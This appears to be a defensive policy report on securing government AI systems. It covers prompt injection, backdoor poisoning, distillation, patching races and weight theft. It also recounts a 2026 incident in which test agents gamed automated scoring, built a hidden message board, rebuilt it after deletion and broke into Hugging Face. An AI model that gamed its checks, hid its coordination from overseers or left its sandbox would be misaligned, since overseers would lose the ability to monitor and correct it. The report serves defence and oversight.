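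The list also contains only attacks that somebody has already thought of. Developers often use known attacks to build a defence, for example by training the model to ignore them, and the model may learn to recognise those examples without learning what makes them dangerous. Researchers had the same problem years earlier with image-recognition programs. According to Nasr and colleagues, the training that meaningfully protected those programs generated new attacks throughout, but it protected only against the kinds of attack it had used.

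An adaptive attacker needs some way to tell which attempts are working. The ministry might notice if hundreds of strange letters arrived in a week. But if its assistant runs on a commercial model, the attacker can subscribe to the same model and practise there first. If the model's weights are public, the attacker can practise on a private computer where nobody is watching. The practice version wouldn't have the ministry's exact instructions and filters, so the first real letter might fail, but the attacker would start with a good idea of what to try.

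A defence that passes even a strong adaptive test may still be insecure, because the test shows only that particular people failed to break it with the time and knowledge they had.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also tamper with a model before anyone uses it, by planting material in its training data. The aim of such data poisoning is often to create a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a certain trigger phrase. An attacker who had planted a backdoor in the mail assistant's model could activate it later by putting the phrase in a letter. A filter would find no suspicious instructions in the letter, and ordinary testing would probably miss the backdoor too, since the testers would not know the phrase.

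Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. That would make large models hard to poison. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1 percent is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment described below.

An attacker may need to add very few documents to a model's training data to manipulate its behaviour. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. To the training data they added 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much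 clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the tokens in the largest model's training data.

Gibberish is only a nuisance, but Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it during training. They then tested other behaviours. In one test, the trigger made an existing model switch from English to German. In another, they further trained a published model with 8 billion weights so that it refused harmful requests unless the trigger was present. In both cases, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

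Nobody has shown publicly that the same number of documents would work on frontier models, which have far more than 13 billion weights. Backdoors can also fade. When Souly and colleagues kept training the German-switching model on clean data, the attack slowly became less reliable, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

The ministry should also be careful about its own training data. If it trains the assistant on ten years of past letters and replies to teach it the house style, the data will include letters written by strangers, and a patient attacker could have sent a few hundred of them. Training only on the officials' replies would be safer, although a reply can quote the letter it answers.

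### Copying a model through its answers

Someone who can ask a model enough questions may be able to copy much of its ability by training another model on its answers. This technique is called distillation, and developers routinely use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. In a distillation attack, an outsider does this without permission.

Protections designed for a model's weights do little to stop someone from collecting its answers. Five billion tokens of answers take up about 20 gigabytes, a hundredth of the size of a two-terabyte weights file, and the output check that Rinberg and colleagues developed passes any genuine answer.

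On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It says they have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew.

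According to the advisory, distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. MiniMax is said to have combined two kinds of attack, using prompt injection to try to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was a MiniMax product.

The agencies also describe how the companies avoided being cut off. They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. They sent requests through cloud providers and through unofficial resellers called "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from. If a provider blocked one route, software switched to another. The companies also checked the quality of the answers, in case the provider had started to tamper with them.

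None of the six immediately responded to Bloomberg's requests for comment (Shepard, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the accusation baseless and described distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use (National Law Review, *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*, 2026). The ministry added that American developers had themselves distilled Chinese models extensively.

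The practice is not confined to China. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that, according to OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train models. But this doesn't answer the more specific charge that the six companies disguised their identities to get around restrictions.

The advisory follows similar accusations by OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI accused DeepSeek in January 2025, and in February 2026 Anthropic accused three of the companies that the advisory names, according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. Both compete with the companies they accused, so the agencies' support for the claim matters. However, some of the dates in the advisory don't seem to fit. NSA, CISA and FBI list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models,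 but R1 came out in early 2025 and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until that August. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind.

A distilled copy may also lack the original's safeguards. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in April that the campaigns could strip away guardrails meant to keep a model's answers neutral and truthful.

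#### Account checks and rate limits

A provider can slow distillation by limiting how many tokens each customer may use. With a limit of 1 million tokens a day, one account would need almost 14 years to collect 5 billion tokens, but 1,000 accounts would need only five days. The limit is therefore useful only if the provider can tell when accounts belong to the same customer.

Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the signs that the agencies recommend looking for, including nonstop use, new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum, and coordinated groups of accounts. The agencies also want stricter identity checks, and want model providers, cloud companies and resellers to compare what they see, since a campaign spread over several of them may look harmless to each.

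Providers can also make answers less useful to a customer they suspect of copying the model. They might vary the style, show less of the model's reasoning, or switch the account to a weaker model without telling the customer. These measures could badly harm honest customers. The ministry's mail assistant would run day and night at a volume no single person could produce, just as a distillation campaign does. If the provider mistook it for one, the assistant would get worse and nobody at the ministry would know why. A government buyer should have its accounts verified in advance and insist on a contract that rules out unannounced changes.

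### What refusals, filters and markers leave open

The first defence against manipulation is usually to train the model to refuse harmful requests, which stops many people who ask directly. It doesn't stop a determined jailbreaker, and it works particularly poorly against prompt injection, because the injected request may be ordinary. For example, sending a file to someone outside the ministry is part of the assistant's job, and whether it is harmful depends on which file, which person and who asked.

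Classifiers are separate programs that check a model's inputs or outputs. An input classifier might hold back a letter that appears to contain instructions, and an output classifier might stop a reply that contains a passport number. Classifiers are easy to add, and Nasr and colleagues consider them useful against unsophisticated attacks. But many of the texts that got past them looked like routine office notes, and a classifier strict enough to block those would also block many real notes.

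Suppose the ministry receives 20,000 messages a day, of which ten contain an injection. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 percent of legitimate messages will hold back about 200 of them, so at least 95 percent of its alarms will be false. If the ministry makes the classifier stricter and the error rate rises to 5 percent, staff will have about 1,000 legitimate messages to check each day. Adding classifiers doesn't solve the problem, because they tend to miss the same injections, and Nasr and colleagues got past several used in combination.

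Separating trusted instructions from untrusted data is a more fundamental defence. The simplest method is to put markers around the letter and train the model to treat everything between them only as information. Several of the defences in the 2025 tests worked roughly like this. Attackers often beat them by making their text look as if it came from the system itself. This worked because the model still read both kinds of text and had to tell them apart.

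A stricter design never shows the letter to the model that decides what to do. One model, which has no access to files or outgoing mail, reads the letter and fills in a form with the sender's name, a reference number and one of 20 permitted subjects. A second model receives only the form. An attacker could still make the first model enter a false reference number, but could hardly fit a set of instructions into a choice from 20 subjects. But many letters don't fit a form, and if the ministry adds a box for "other details", an attacker can again get instructions to the second model.

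### Screening outside data in the SL5 draft

Even an air-gapped laboratory has to bring in data and software, which can carry the same attacks. Thiergart and colleagues therefore treat outside data much like a delivery of equipment from an unknown supplier. Automated tools in a separate staging area screen it for poisoning, jailbreaks and other hostile content. The rule covers anything a model might take as input, including images, audio, configuration files and code. Code is included because an attacker could plant text in it to fool an AI system that reviews software for flaws.

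Data that the tools flag or cannot classify stays in quarantine until a person reviews it. The organisation can review all the quarantined data or only a sample, depending on its staffing and the number of false alarms. It should apply stricter thresholds where a mistake would do more damage, such as with training data.

This arrangement depends heavily on the automated tools. People mainly see what the tools have flagged, so a poisoned document that looks normal to the tools may pass without human review. Thiergart and colleagues describe reliable detection as an open research problem and say that the best available measures are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". Their draft requires organisations to invest in detection research, but they are unsure whether the necessary breakthroughs will come.

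Staging is more suitable for training data, which can wait a week, than for the mail assistant, whose users expect answers the same day. The ministry could still hold back attachments and anything that looks like code, and let plain text through more quickly, but a prompt injection can be written entirely in plain text.

### Human approval

The ministry can require an official to approve anything the assistant does that would be hard to undo. This is a strong safeguard if the official really checks. Suppose the assistant writes 400 replies a day and each takes 30 seconds to approve. That is more than three hours of dull work, and most people would soon start approving replies without reading them. If only messages that carry an attachment or go to a new address need approval, there might be 20 a day, which an official could check properly in ten minutes.

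The official also needs to see what is actually being sent. A manipulated model could describe an outgoing message as "acknowledgement of receipt" when it has a confidential file attached. Ordinary software, not the model, should therefore display the recipient, the full text and the attachments.

### Removing permissions from the mail assistant

All of these defences try to prevent the model from being fooled or to detect when it has been. Least privilege, an old principle in computer security, is based on the assumption that the model will sometimes be fooled. Each program gets only the access it needs, which limits what an attacker who takes control of it can do.

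The theft of the confidential file depended on the assistant being able to read a stranger's letter, search the files and send messages. Removing any one of these abilities stops that theft, even if the model obeys the attacker completely.

| Permission removed | What the attacker's letter could still achieve | Cost to the ministry |
|---|---|---|
| None | Find confidential files and send them anywhere | None |
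| Searching files | Send false or embarrassing replies in the ministry's name, or leak other letters the model has in view | Officials look up the files themselves |
| Sending messages | Mislead an official with a false summary or draft | Officials send every reply themselves |
| Reading outside mail | Nothing, because the letter never reaches the model | The assistant can no longer do its main job |

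Removing the assistant's ability to send is probably the best choice for a ministry with very sensitive files. The assistant would still read, search and draft, which are the slow parts of the work.

A ministry that wants automatic replies could narrow the assistant's permissions instead, using two rules. The assistant may reply only to the person who wrote the letter, and it may search only that person's case file. The first rule achieves little by itself, since the letter writer may be the attacker. With both rules in place, a successful injection at a ministry holding 500,000 files exposes only one, the attacker's own. To get anyone else's file, the attacker would have to impersonate that person convincingly, so the ministry also needs a reliable way to check who sent each letter.

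Software outside the model has to enforce these rules, because an attacker may get the model to ignore a written instruction such as "never send confidential files". The software should block such a transfer whatever the model outputs. The ministry also has to look for less obvious ways information could leak. An assistant that can't send messages but can open web pages may still leak information, because a request for a page can carry data to whoever runs the site.

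The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked detailed permissions for AI agents third in importance among the areas they considered. The paper discloses that one of its authors co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents, but the case for limiting permissions doesn't depend on the ranking. The limits work equally well against a jailbreak, a prompt injection or a backdoor because they apply regardless of why the model misbehaved.

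Permissions are hardest to control when several assistants work together. Suppose the ministry stops its mail assistant from sending messages but lets it save notes in a shared folder. A second assistant, which arranges meetings, reads the folder and can send invitations to anyone. The mail assistant could copy an attacker's instructions and a confidential paragraph into a note, and the second assistant could send the paragraph out in an invitation. Each assistant's permissions look reasonable alone, so the ministry has to work out what the assistants could do together.

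## Whether defence can keep pace

Anything on a government network can contain flaws, including the software that enforces an assistant's permissions. AI helps attackers find and exploit these flaws, and it helps defenders find and repair them. Which side gains more depends largely on how long it takes to find, exploit and repair a flaw.

### Four times to compare

The steps are finding a flaw, turning it into a working attack, writing a repair to the software (usually called a patch), and installing the patch on every machine that needs it.

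Publishing a patch starts a race, because attackers can compare the new version of a program with the old one to find the flaw. If an attack is ready one day after the patch comes out and a department takes 30 days to install the patch everywhere, its last machines are open to attack for 29 days. If the department updates the same number of machines each day, the average machine is exposed for about 14 days, but an attacker can look for the machines that are patched last.

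Finding flaws faster does nothing to shorten those 29 days. Cutting installation from 30 days to seven would reduce them to six.

Finding flaws faster does help when the attacker knows about the flaw first. Suppose the attacker again needs one day to build an attack, and the developer finds the flaw 60 days after the attacker did. The developer then takes 14 days to write a patch and the department takes 30 to install it, so the department is exposed for 103 days (60 + 14 + 30 − 1). If AI let the developer find the flaw six days after the attacker, the exposure would fall to 49 days, 30 of them spent on installation.

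Attackers already exploit some flaws within days of publication, and the delay seems to be shrinking. The security firm Rapid7, cited by the software company FOSSA, found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on CISA's list of flaws known to have been exploited fell from 8.5 days to five in a single year. The first attacks probably came earlier, since CISA lists a flaw only after someone has exploited it. However, the figure leaves out the many flaws that nobody is known to have attacked.

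### How fast attacking ability grows

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks frontier models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

Other estimates are similar. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, tested models with help from ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI calculated another estimate from METR's results on software tasks, which need related skills.

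| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, cyber tasks since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| AISI, cyber tasks, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus, cyber tasks since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, cyber tasks, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR's data, software tasks since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

All of these estimates depend on a small number of models, but no single model was responsible for AISI's February figure. Leaving out any one of them gave a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

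The most recent evidence is AISI's December report on the Zero Energy network. It can't be turned into a doubling time, because a model either solves the network or doesn't. AISI called the progress since April "striking" and saw no evidence that it would slow down, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. But GPT-6 Astra solved none of the "Elite" challenges, the hardest in Irregular's set.

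These rates matter most for slow decisions. If a department takes two years to buy a new system, the length of task that models can complete would grow eightfold in that time at AISI's November rate and about 34-fold at its February rate. Being able to complete tasks 34 times as long doesn't mean doing 34 times as much damage, and AISI warns that its curve is not a forecast. But a specification based on the attackers that exist when the department signs the contract will probably be out of date when the system is delivered.

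### The head start over published models

Defenders have some time to prepare because the most capable models are usually closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights and controls who can use them. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, have so far been less capable. Once an open-weight model catches up, attackers no longer need access to the closed one.

In July 2026 AISI measured how far two leading Chinese open-weight models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, lag behind closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. On short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched only Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2.

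The range may be too narrow for V4-Pro. On The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network described earlier, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months before it and was not a leading cyber model even then. But AISI estimated that a long attempt would cost $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.6, so an attacker could make about 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6.

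A newer open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, soon did better. In tests by AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), it completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Kimi K3 was released only about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also reports a test of whether models could turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into attacks. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program, while the best closed models did so 20 times on average. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly found that the model could solve some long tasks that closed models had first solved in early 2026, but was less reliable over long operations. The length of the closed models' head start therefore depends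 on which part of an attack is measured.

Defenders can count on at most about four to seven months against criminals who use published models, and many will have less. If a department gets access to a new closed model two months after its release, a four-month gap before published models catch up leaves it two months to scan its software, obtain patches and install them. The gap offers no protection against a state that has an equally good model of its own or a stolen copy of a closed one.

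### Why defenders might win

Developers can lengthen defenders' head start by giving them access first. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, in which about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software used Mythos Preview to look for flaws in that software before any general release of the model. In August OpenAI offered vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions on security work. Many defenders have found that ordinary frontier models often refuse their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Refusals hinder an attacker with an open-weight model less. When V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers simply asked again.

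Defenders also have an advantage when they own the software. The best-documented example is Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as it had fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla then found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of the browser while testing the stronger Mythos Preview. Attackers can also read Firefox's public code, but Mozilla could check each finding, write the patch and send it to users without waiting for anyone else.

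AI can write patches too. Anthropic sells companies a tool, Claude Security, that scans their code and proposes repairs. Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (May 2026) reports that customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says this was fast largely because companies were fixing their own code. The figure comes from the tool's seller and does not show how many repairs caused new problems.

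The most lasting improvement would be software with fewer flaws to begin with. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked using AI to write more secure code fifth in importance and formal verification ninth. Nevo wants DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to expand its work on verification and on rewriting existing software. DARPA already has a programme to translate code from C, an old and widely used language, into Rust. Rust prevents most memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the part of memory it should be using. Most of the publicly recorded flaws that Claude has found are memory errors, so rewriting a program in Rust could remove many flaws at once, including undiscovered ones.

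In the long run, defenders benefit because a patched flaw normally stays patched. If they remove flaws faster than programmers add new ones, attackers will gradually run out of easy targets. This is far from guaranteed, because AI also lets people produce new code very quickly, and Gekker and colleagues warn that it can speed up the release of vulnerable software.

### What Project Glasswing found and what was repaired

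Anthropic also uses its models to scan open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Volunteers maintain much of it, and governments rely on it heavily. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the results, and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the count as of May.

| Stage | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
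| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by the maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Patch installed by users | Not measured | Not measured |

Over those 164 days, the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number without one nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Total reports grew by about 21 a day and total patches by about three. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to fix the flaws already reported, even if Anthropic sent no more.

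In May, Anthropic had a good reason for the low number of patches. By convention, developers get 90 days to repair a flaw before its finder publishes the details, and most of that time had not passed. This no longer explains the backlog, because by November all 1,596 flaws reported by May were more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had been for these flaws, about 60 percent of the flaws would still have had no known patch.

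People are the main bottleneck. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report. A maintainer then has to design a fix that doesn't break anything else. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. By November, outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as real, but only 1,862 of the findings they reviewed had gone to maintainers. Some of the others were duplicates, but Anthropic says a lack of capacity held many back.

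The counts are imprecise. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its November reports straight to maintainers without an independent check, so some may be false alarms. Anthropic may also miss patches that maintainers release quietly. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company lowered some totals in November after finding that many reports were duplicates.

Outside critics have found larger problems. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's headline count of 421 patched flaws with its detailed ledger, which showed only 202. Among the flaws for which the ledger also gave a maintainer's rating, Claude had rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, but the maintainers agreed for only 51.3 percent. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, though anyone can check the comparison against the public ledger.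 Bruce Schneier, a security expert, objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking people to trust claims whose details it had not released.

Their criticisms make the number of dangerous flaws less certain, but also make the gap between finding and repairing flaws look wider. The figures also cover only open-source software. Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the programme's first weeks, but Anthropic has not said how many of these have been repaired. A maintainer's patch is also only the third of the four steps, and Anthropic points out that users may not have installed it.

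### Why defenders might lose

Government networks contain many systems that are hard to patch, because the supplier may have gone out of business or nobody may remember how the code works. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, on the annual report of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes old systems in critical sectors, such as energy, that were never meant to be connected to the internet. In *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026), the NCSC tells organisations to prepare for a wave of repairs to problems that have built up over decades.

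Defenders are also slower to adopt new tools. An attacker can try a new model on the day it comes out, but a department may first need a security review, a budget and a contract. Nevo warns that such steps could leave defence behind. Gekker and colleagues add that even when a fix exists, cost, a lack of staff, or the work of distributing and integrating it can delay its use.

Patches sometimes break the services they are meant to protect. Suppose a benefits agency installs 200 patches a year, and each has a 1 percent chance of interrupting payments. It should expect two interruptions a year, or ten if the number of patches rises fivefold. Such a rise is plausible, since Anthropic says one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. More testing would reduce the interruptions but leave systems vulnerable for longer. The agency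 can limit both problems by installing each patch on a few machines first, watching them for some hours and then updating the rest.

An attacker may need only one way in. If a department has 50 separate systems and each has a 98 percent chance of being fully patched on a given day, the chance that at least one isn't is about 64 percent (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Patching also doesn't block every route. The NCSC found that 88 percent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways, and two of them, phishing and the misuse of valid accounts, don't require a software flaw.

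This argument can be overstated. An attacker who gets in through one unpatched machine still has to reach something valuable without setting off an alarm, so the defender also gets several chances to detect the attack.

### Which government systems fit which case

Neither argument applies to a whole government. The table gives a rough judgement for five common kinds of system.

| System | What decides the race | Who is likely to gain more from AI |
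|---|---|---|
| Online services built and run by the department | One team can find a flaw, repair it and install the patch | Defenders |
| Laptops and browsers that update automatically | How fast the supplier responds and staff restart their machines | Defenders |
| Bought software on the department's own servers | The supplier writes the patch, but the department has to test and install it | Either side, depending on the contract and staffing |
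| Old payment and records systems | Few people understand the code, and an outage stops essential payments | Attackers |
| Control systems for power and water | Operators can rarely stop the equipment, and some has no patches | Attackers |

The first two kinds of system can plausibly meet the NCSC's advice to deal with flaws within hours rather than days. In the earlier example, where an attack took one day to build, a department that installed the patch everywhere within 12 hours would have no exposure.

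For the last two, patching faster is often hopeless, and it is better to make the system harder to reach. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC's deputy technology chief advised organisations to remove internet access from systems that don't need it, and to take old systems offline if nobody can scan, patch or monitor them effectively. Departments should also keep such systems separate from well-maintained ones, so that an attacker who breaks into an old records system can't use it to reach everything else.

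AI assistants don't fit into the table, because nobody has a patch that reliably stops prompt injection.

### Facilities and chips

A department that has neglected its software can still catch up within months if it finds the money and staff, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that nobody can add shielded buildings and secure chips at short notice.

This is why the SL5 task force plans to prepare early, so that by 2028 or 2029 a company could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

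The work has to begin before anyone is sure it will be needed. Suppose suitable chips take three years to design and deliver, and the switch to them can begin only after they arrive. A company that wants SL5 in force by January 2030 then had to agree the design with its supplier by July 2026, which would leave six months for the switch.

During a six-month switch, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete would grow about 2.4 times at AISI's February rate. Open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months, so an ability that only closed models had when the company decided to switch could be freely available by the time it finished. The company should therefore base its decision on the attackers it expects at the end of the switch.

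The facility will have to resist attackers who come years after it is built, because the company cannot rebuild it every year. That is a strong reason to rely on barriers that better hacking skills alone cannot defeat, such as air gaps, one-way links and physical limits on how fast data can leave. The company can update software, staff rules and monitoring as attackers improve.

### What a planner should track

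To tell whether its defences are keeping pace, a government should record a few measures separately for each kind of system, because an average could hide a payment system that nobody has patched for a year.

| Measure | Reading that shows defence falling behind |
|---|---|
| Time from a patch's publication to the first known attack | Shorter than the time the department needs to install the patch |
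| Time to install a serious patch on 95 percent of machines, and on the last one | Rising, or months longer for the last machine than for most |
| Known flaws without a patch in software the government uses | Growing from one quarter to the next |
| Patches that interrupt a service | So many that managers start to postpone other patches |
| Gap between closed and open-weight models on cyber tasks | Shorter than the time needed to get access to a new closed model, scan the software and install repairs |
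| Connected systems that staff cannot patch or monitor | Any increase |
| Date when an SL5 facility will be ready | Later than the developer's forecast of when it will need one, minus six months for the switch |

Public figures for the time to a known attack, the backlog of unpatched flaws and the open-weight gap have all moved in the attackers' favour. None of them shows how quickly a particular department installs its patches, which is probably the most useful number in the table and one the department can measure from its own records.

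## Preparing for a theft or for an AI that leaves its bounds

Better defences make a serious breach less likely but can't rule one out, so a government also needs to plan for two kinds of failure. Somebody may steal the weights, or an AI system may do things its operators never asked for, without anyone having broken in.

### After a theft of the weights

The owner can't recall a stolen copy of a model or restore its safeguards. Paying a ransom wouldn't help, because the thief can't prove they have deleted every copy. But the owner can limit the harm, especially in the days before the thief has the model running.

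Investigators should first establish which model the thief copied, how much of the file left the network, and whether the thief also has the keys to decrypt it. A bandwidth limit helps because it caps the possible loss. At 1 megabyte a second, an intruder with three days of access could have taken at most about 260 gigabytes, which is 13 percent of a two-terabyte file or about half of a copy compressed to a quarter of that size. An incomplete file is much less useful, though a skilled thief might retrain the missing part. Investigators should also check that nobody has altered the owner's remaining copy.

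If someone steals a model, the agencies and companies that use it need a quick warning, because the thief can practise attacks on the copy. They may have to restrict what their version can do until the owner replaces it.

The owner's main advantage is that it still has the original model. The owner can use a version without safeguards to search government software for the flaws the thief is likely to find, and start repairing them first. CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) already link responding to intrusions with repairing software flaws in civilian agencies. After a theft of weights, the repairs would have to go well beyond the flaw that let the thief in, because the stolen model could attack any system it can reach.

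A government can also try to deny the thief computing power, for example by tightening export controls or asking cloud companies to check large new customers. These measures would hardly stop a thief from running a single copy of the model. If each chip has 192 gigabytes of memory, 11 chips can hold a two-terabyte model and three can hold the compressed copy, and a criminal gang could rent that many. The measures are more useful for limiting how many copies a thief can run at once, but a rival state with large data centres, which would gain most from running thousands of copies, already has the chips.

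### A model as an insider

A model that sabotages research or copies itself to outside computers is an insider, as Thiergart and colleagues recognise, because its operators have already given it access and work. But many of the usual precautions against dishonest employees don't apply, since a model has no former colleagues to interview or bank account to check. Copies of one model also share its faults, so thousands of them may misbehave in the same way at once.

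Much of the protection against foreign states also works against a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. A limit on outgoing data slows the transfer of the weights no matter who is sending them, and a rule that only signed code may run restricts a model as well as a hacker. This is presumably why Thiergart and colleagues say that the defences against the two threats overlap substantially. Their first version has no measures aimed specifically at misaligned models, but they expect later versions to address the problem more directly.

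Leaving this for later makes some sense, because the first version concentrates on things that take years to build, and a company can add monitoring software much faster than it can build a shielded room. But a model that writes research code could introduce subtle errors without sending anything out, so an air gap would not stop it.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The best-documented case of AI agents leaving their bounds is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. An unreleased research model was responsible for much of the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents' actions were an unintended by-product of trying to solve the tests.

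Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had made, and that about 700 of them later joined the activity against Hugging Face. Two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' behaviour for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

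The agents did not set out to attack the company. Many believed their assigned tasks were impossible, so they looked for ways to fool the automated scoring. They shared what they found and divided up the work. One agent issued about 10 percent of all the assignments posted while it was active, and other agents often passed on parts of their assignments.

OpenAI had several warnings. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) compiles the sequence from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. Agents began leaving one another notes on an internal service in May, and on May 26 some of them gained indirect access to the internet. An internal team noticed this, according to *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone). On July 4 the agents' activity overloaded the service and caused an outage. OpenAI fixed the flaw, cancelled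 the stolen credentials and deleted the messages, but Shivam reports that by July 8 the agents had begun to rebuild their message board. The people who repaired the outage did not know what the agents' communication meant, according to *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* (Washenko, 2026).

The agents then got into Hugging Face's systems and downloaded source code and other information, doing much of this within 13 hours. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI connected its agents to it on July 20, 55 days after agents had first reached the internet. According to Willison, OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that its agents had obtained, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because someone had used them in the attack.

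The UK's AISI reacted much faster to its own incident that summer. Its monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system, and staff contained the problem within an hour, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*.

OpenAI has acknowledged that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signs. Besides tightening network access, it plans to monitor its models' written reasoning more closely and centralise its response to incidents. It says the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. If so, the company already had a way to detect the activity but was not using it on its riskiest model. To measure what a model can do, testers may need to switch off its refusals, but they can usually leave the monitoring on.

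### What counts as a control incident

On October 16, 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance on such failures, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant actions they were not instructed to take, and those actions compromise the rules or controls their operator has set to limit the task or keep people in charge. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become such an incident.

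The threshold for a control incident is lower than for "loss of control", a term that *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses for failures of human oversight with potentially catastrophic consequences. A control incident doesn't have to involve hacking. It could be an agent making an unauthorised payment or moving machinery it was supposed to leave alone.

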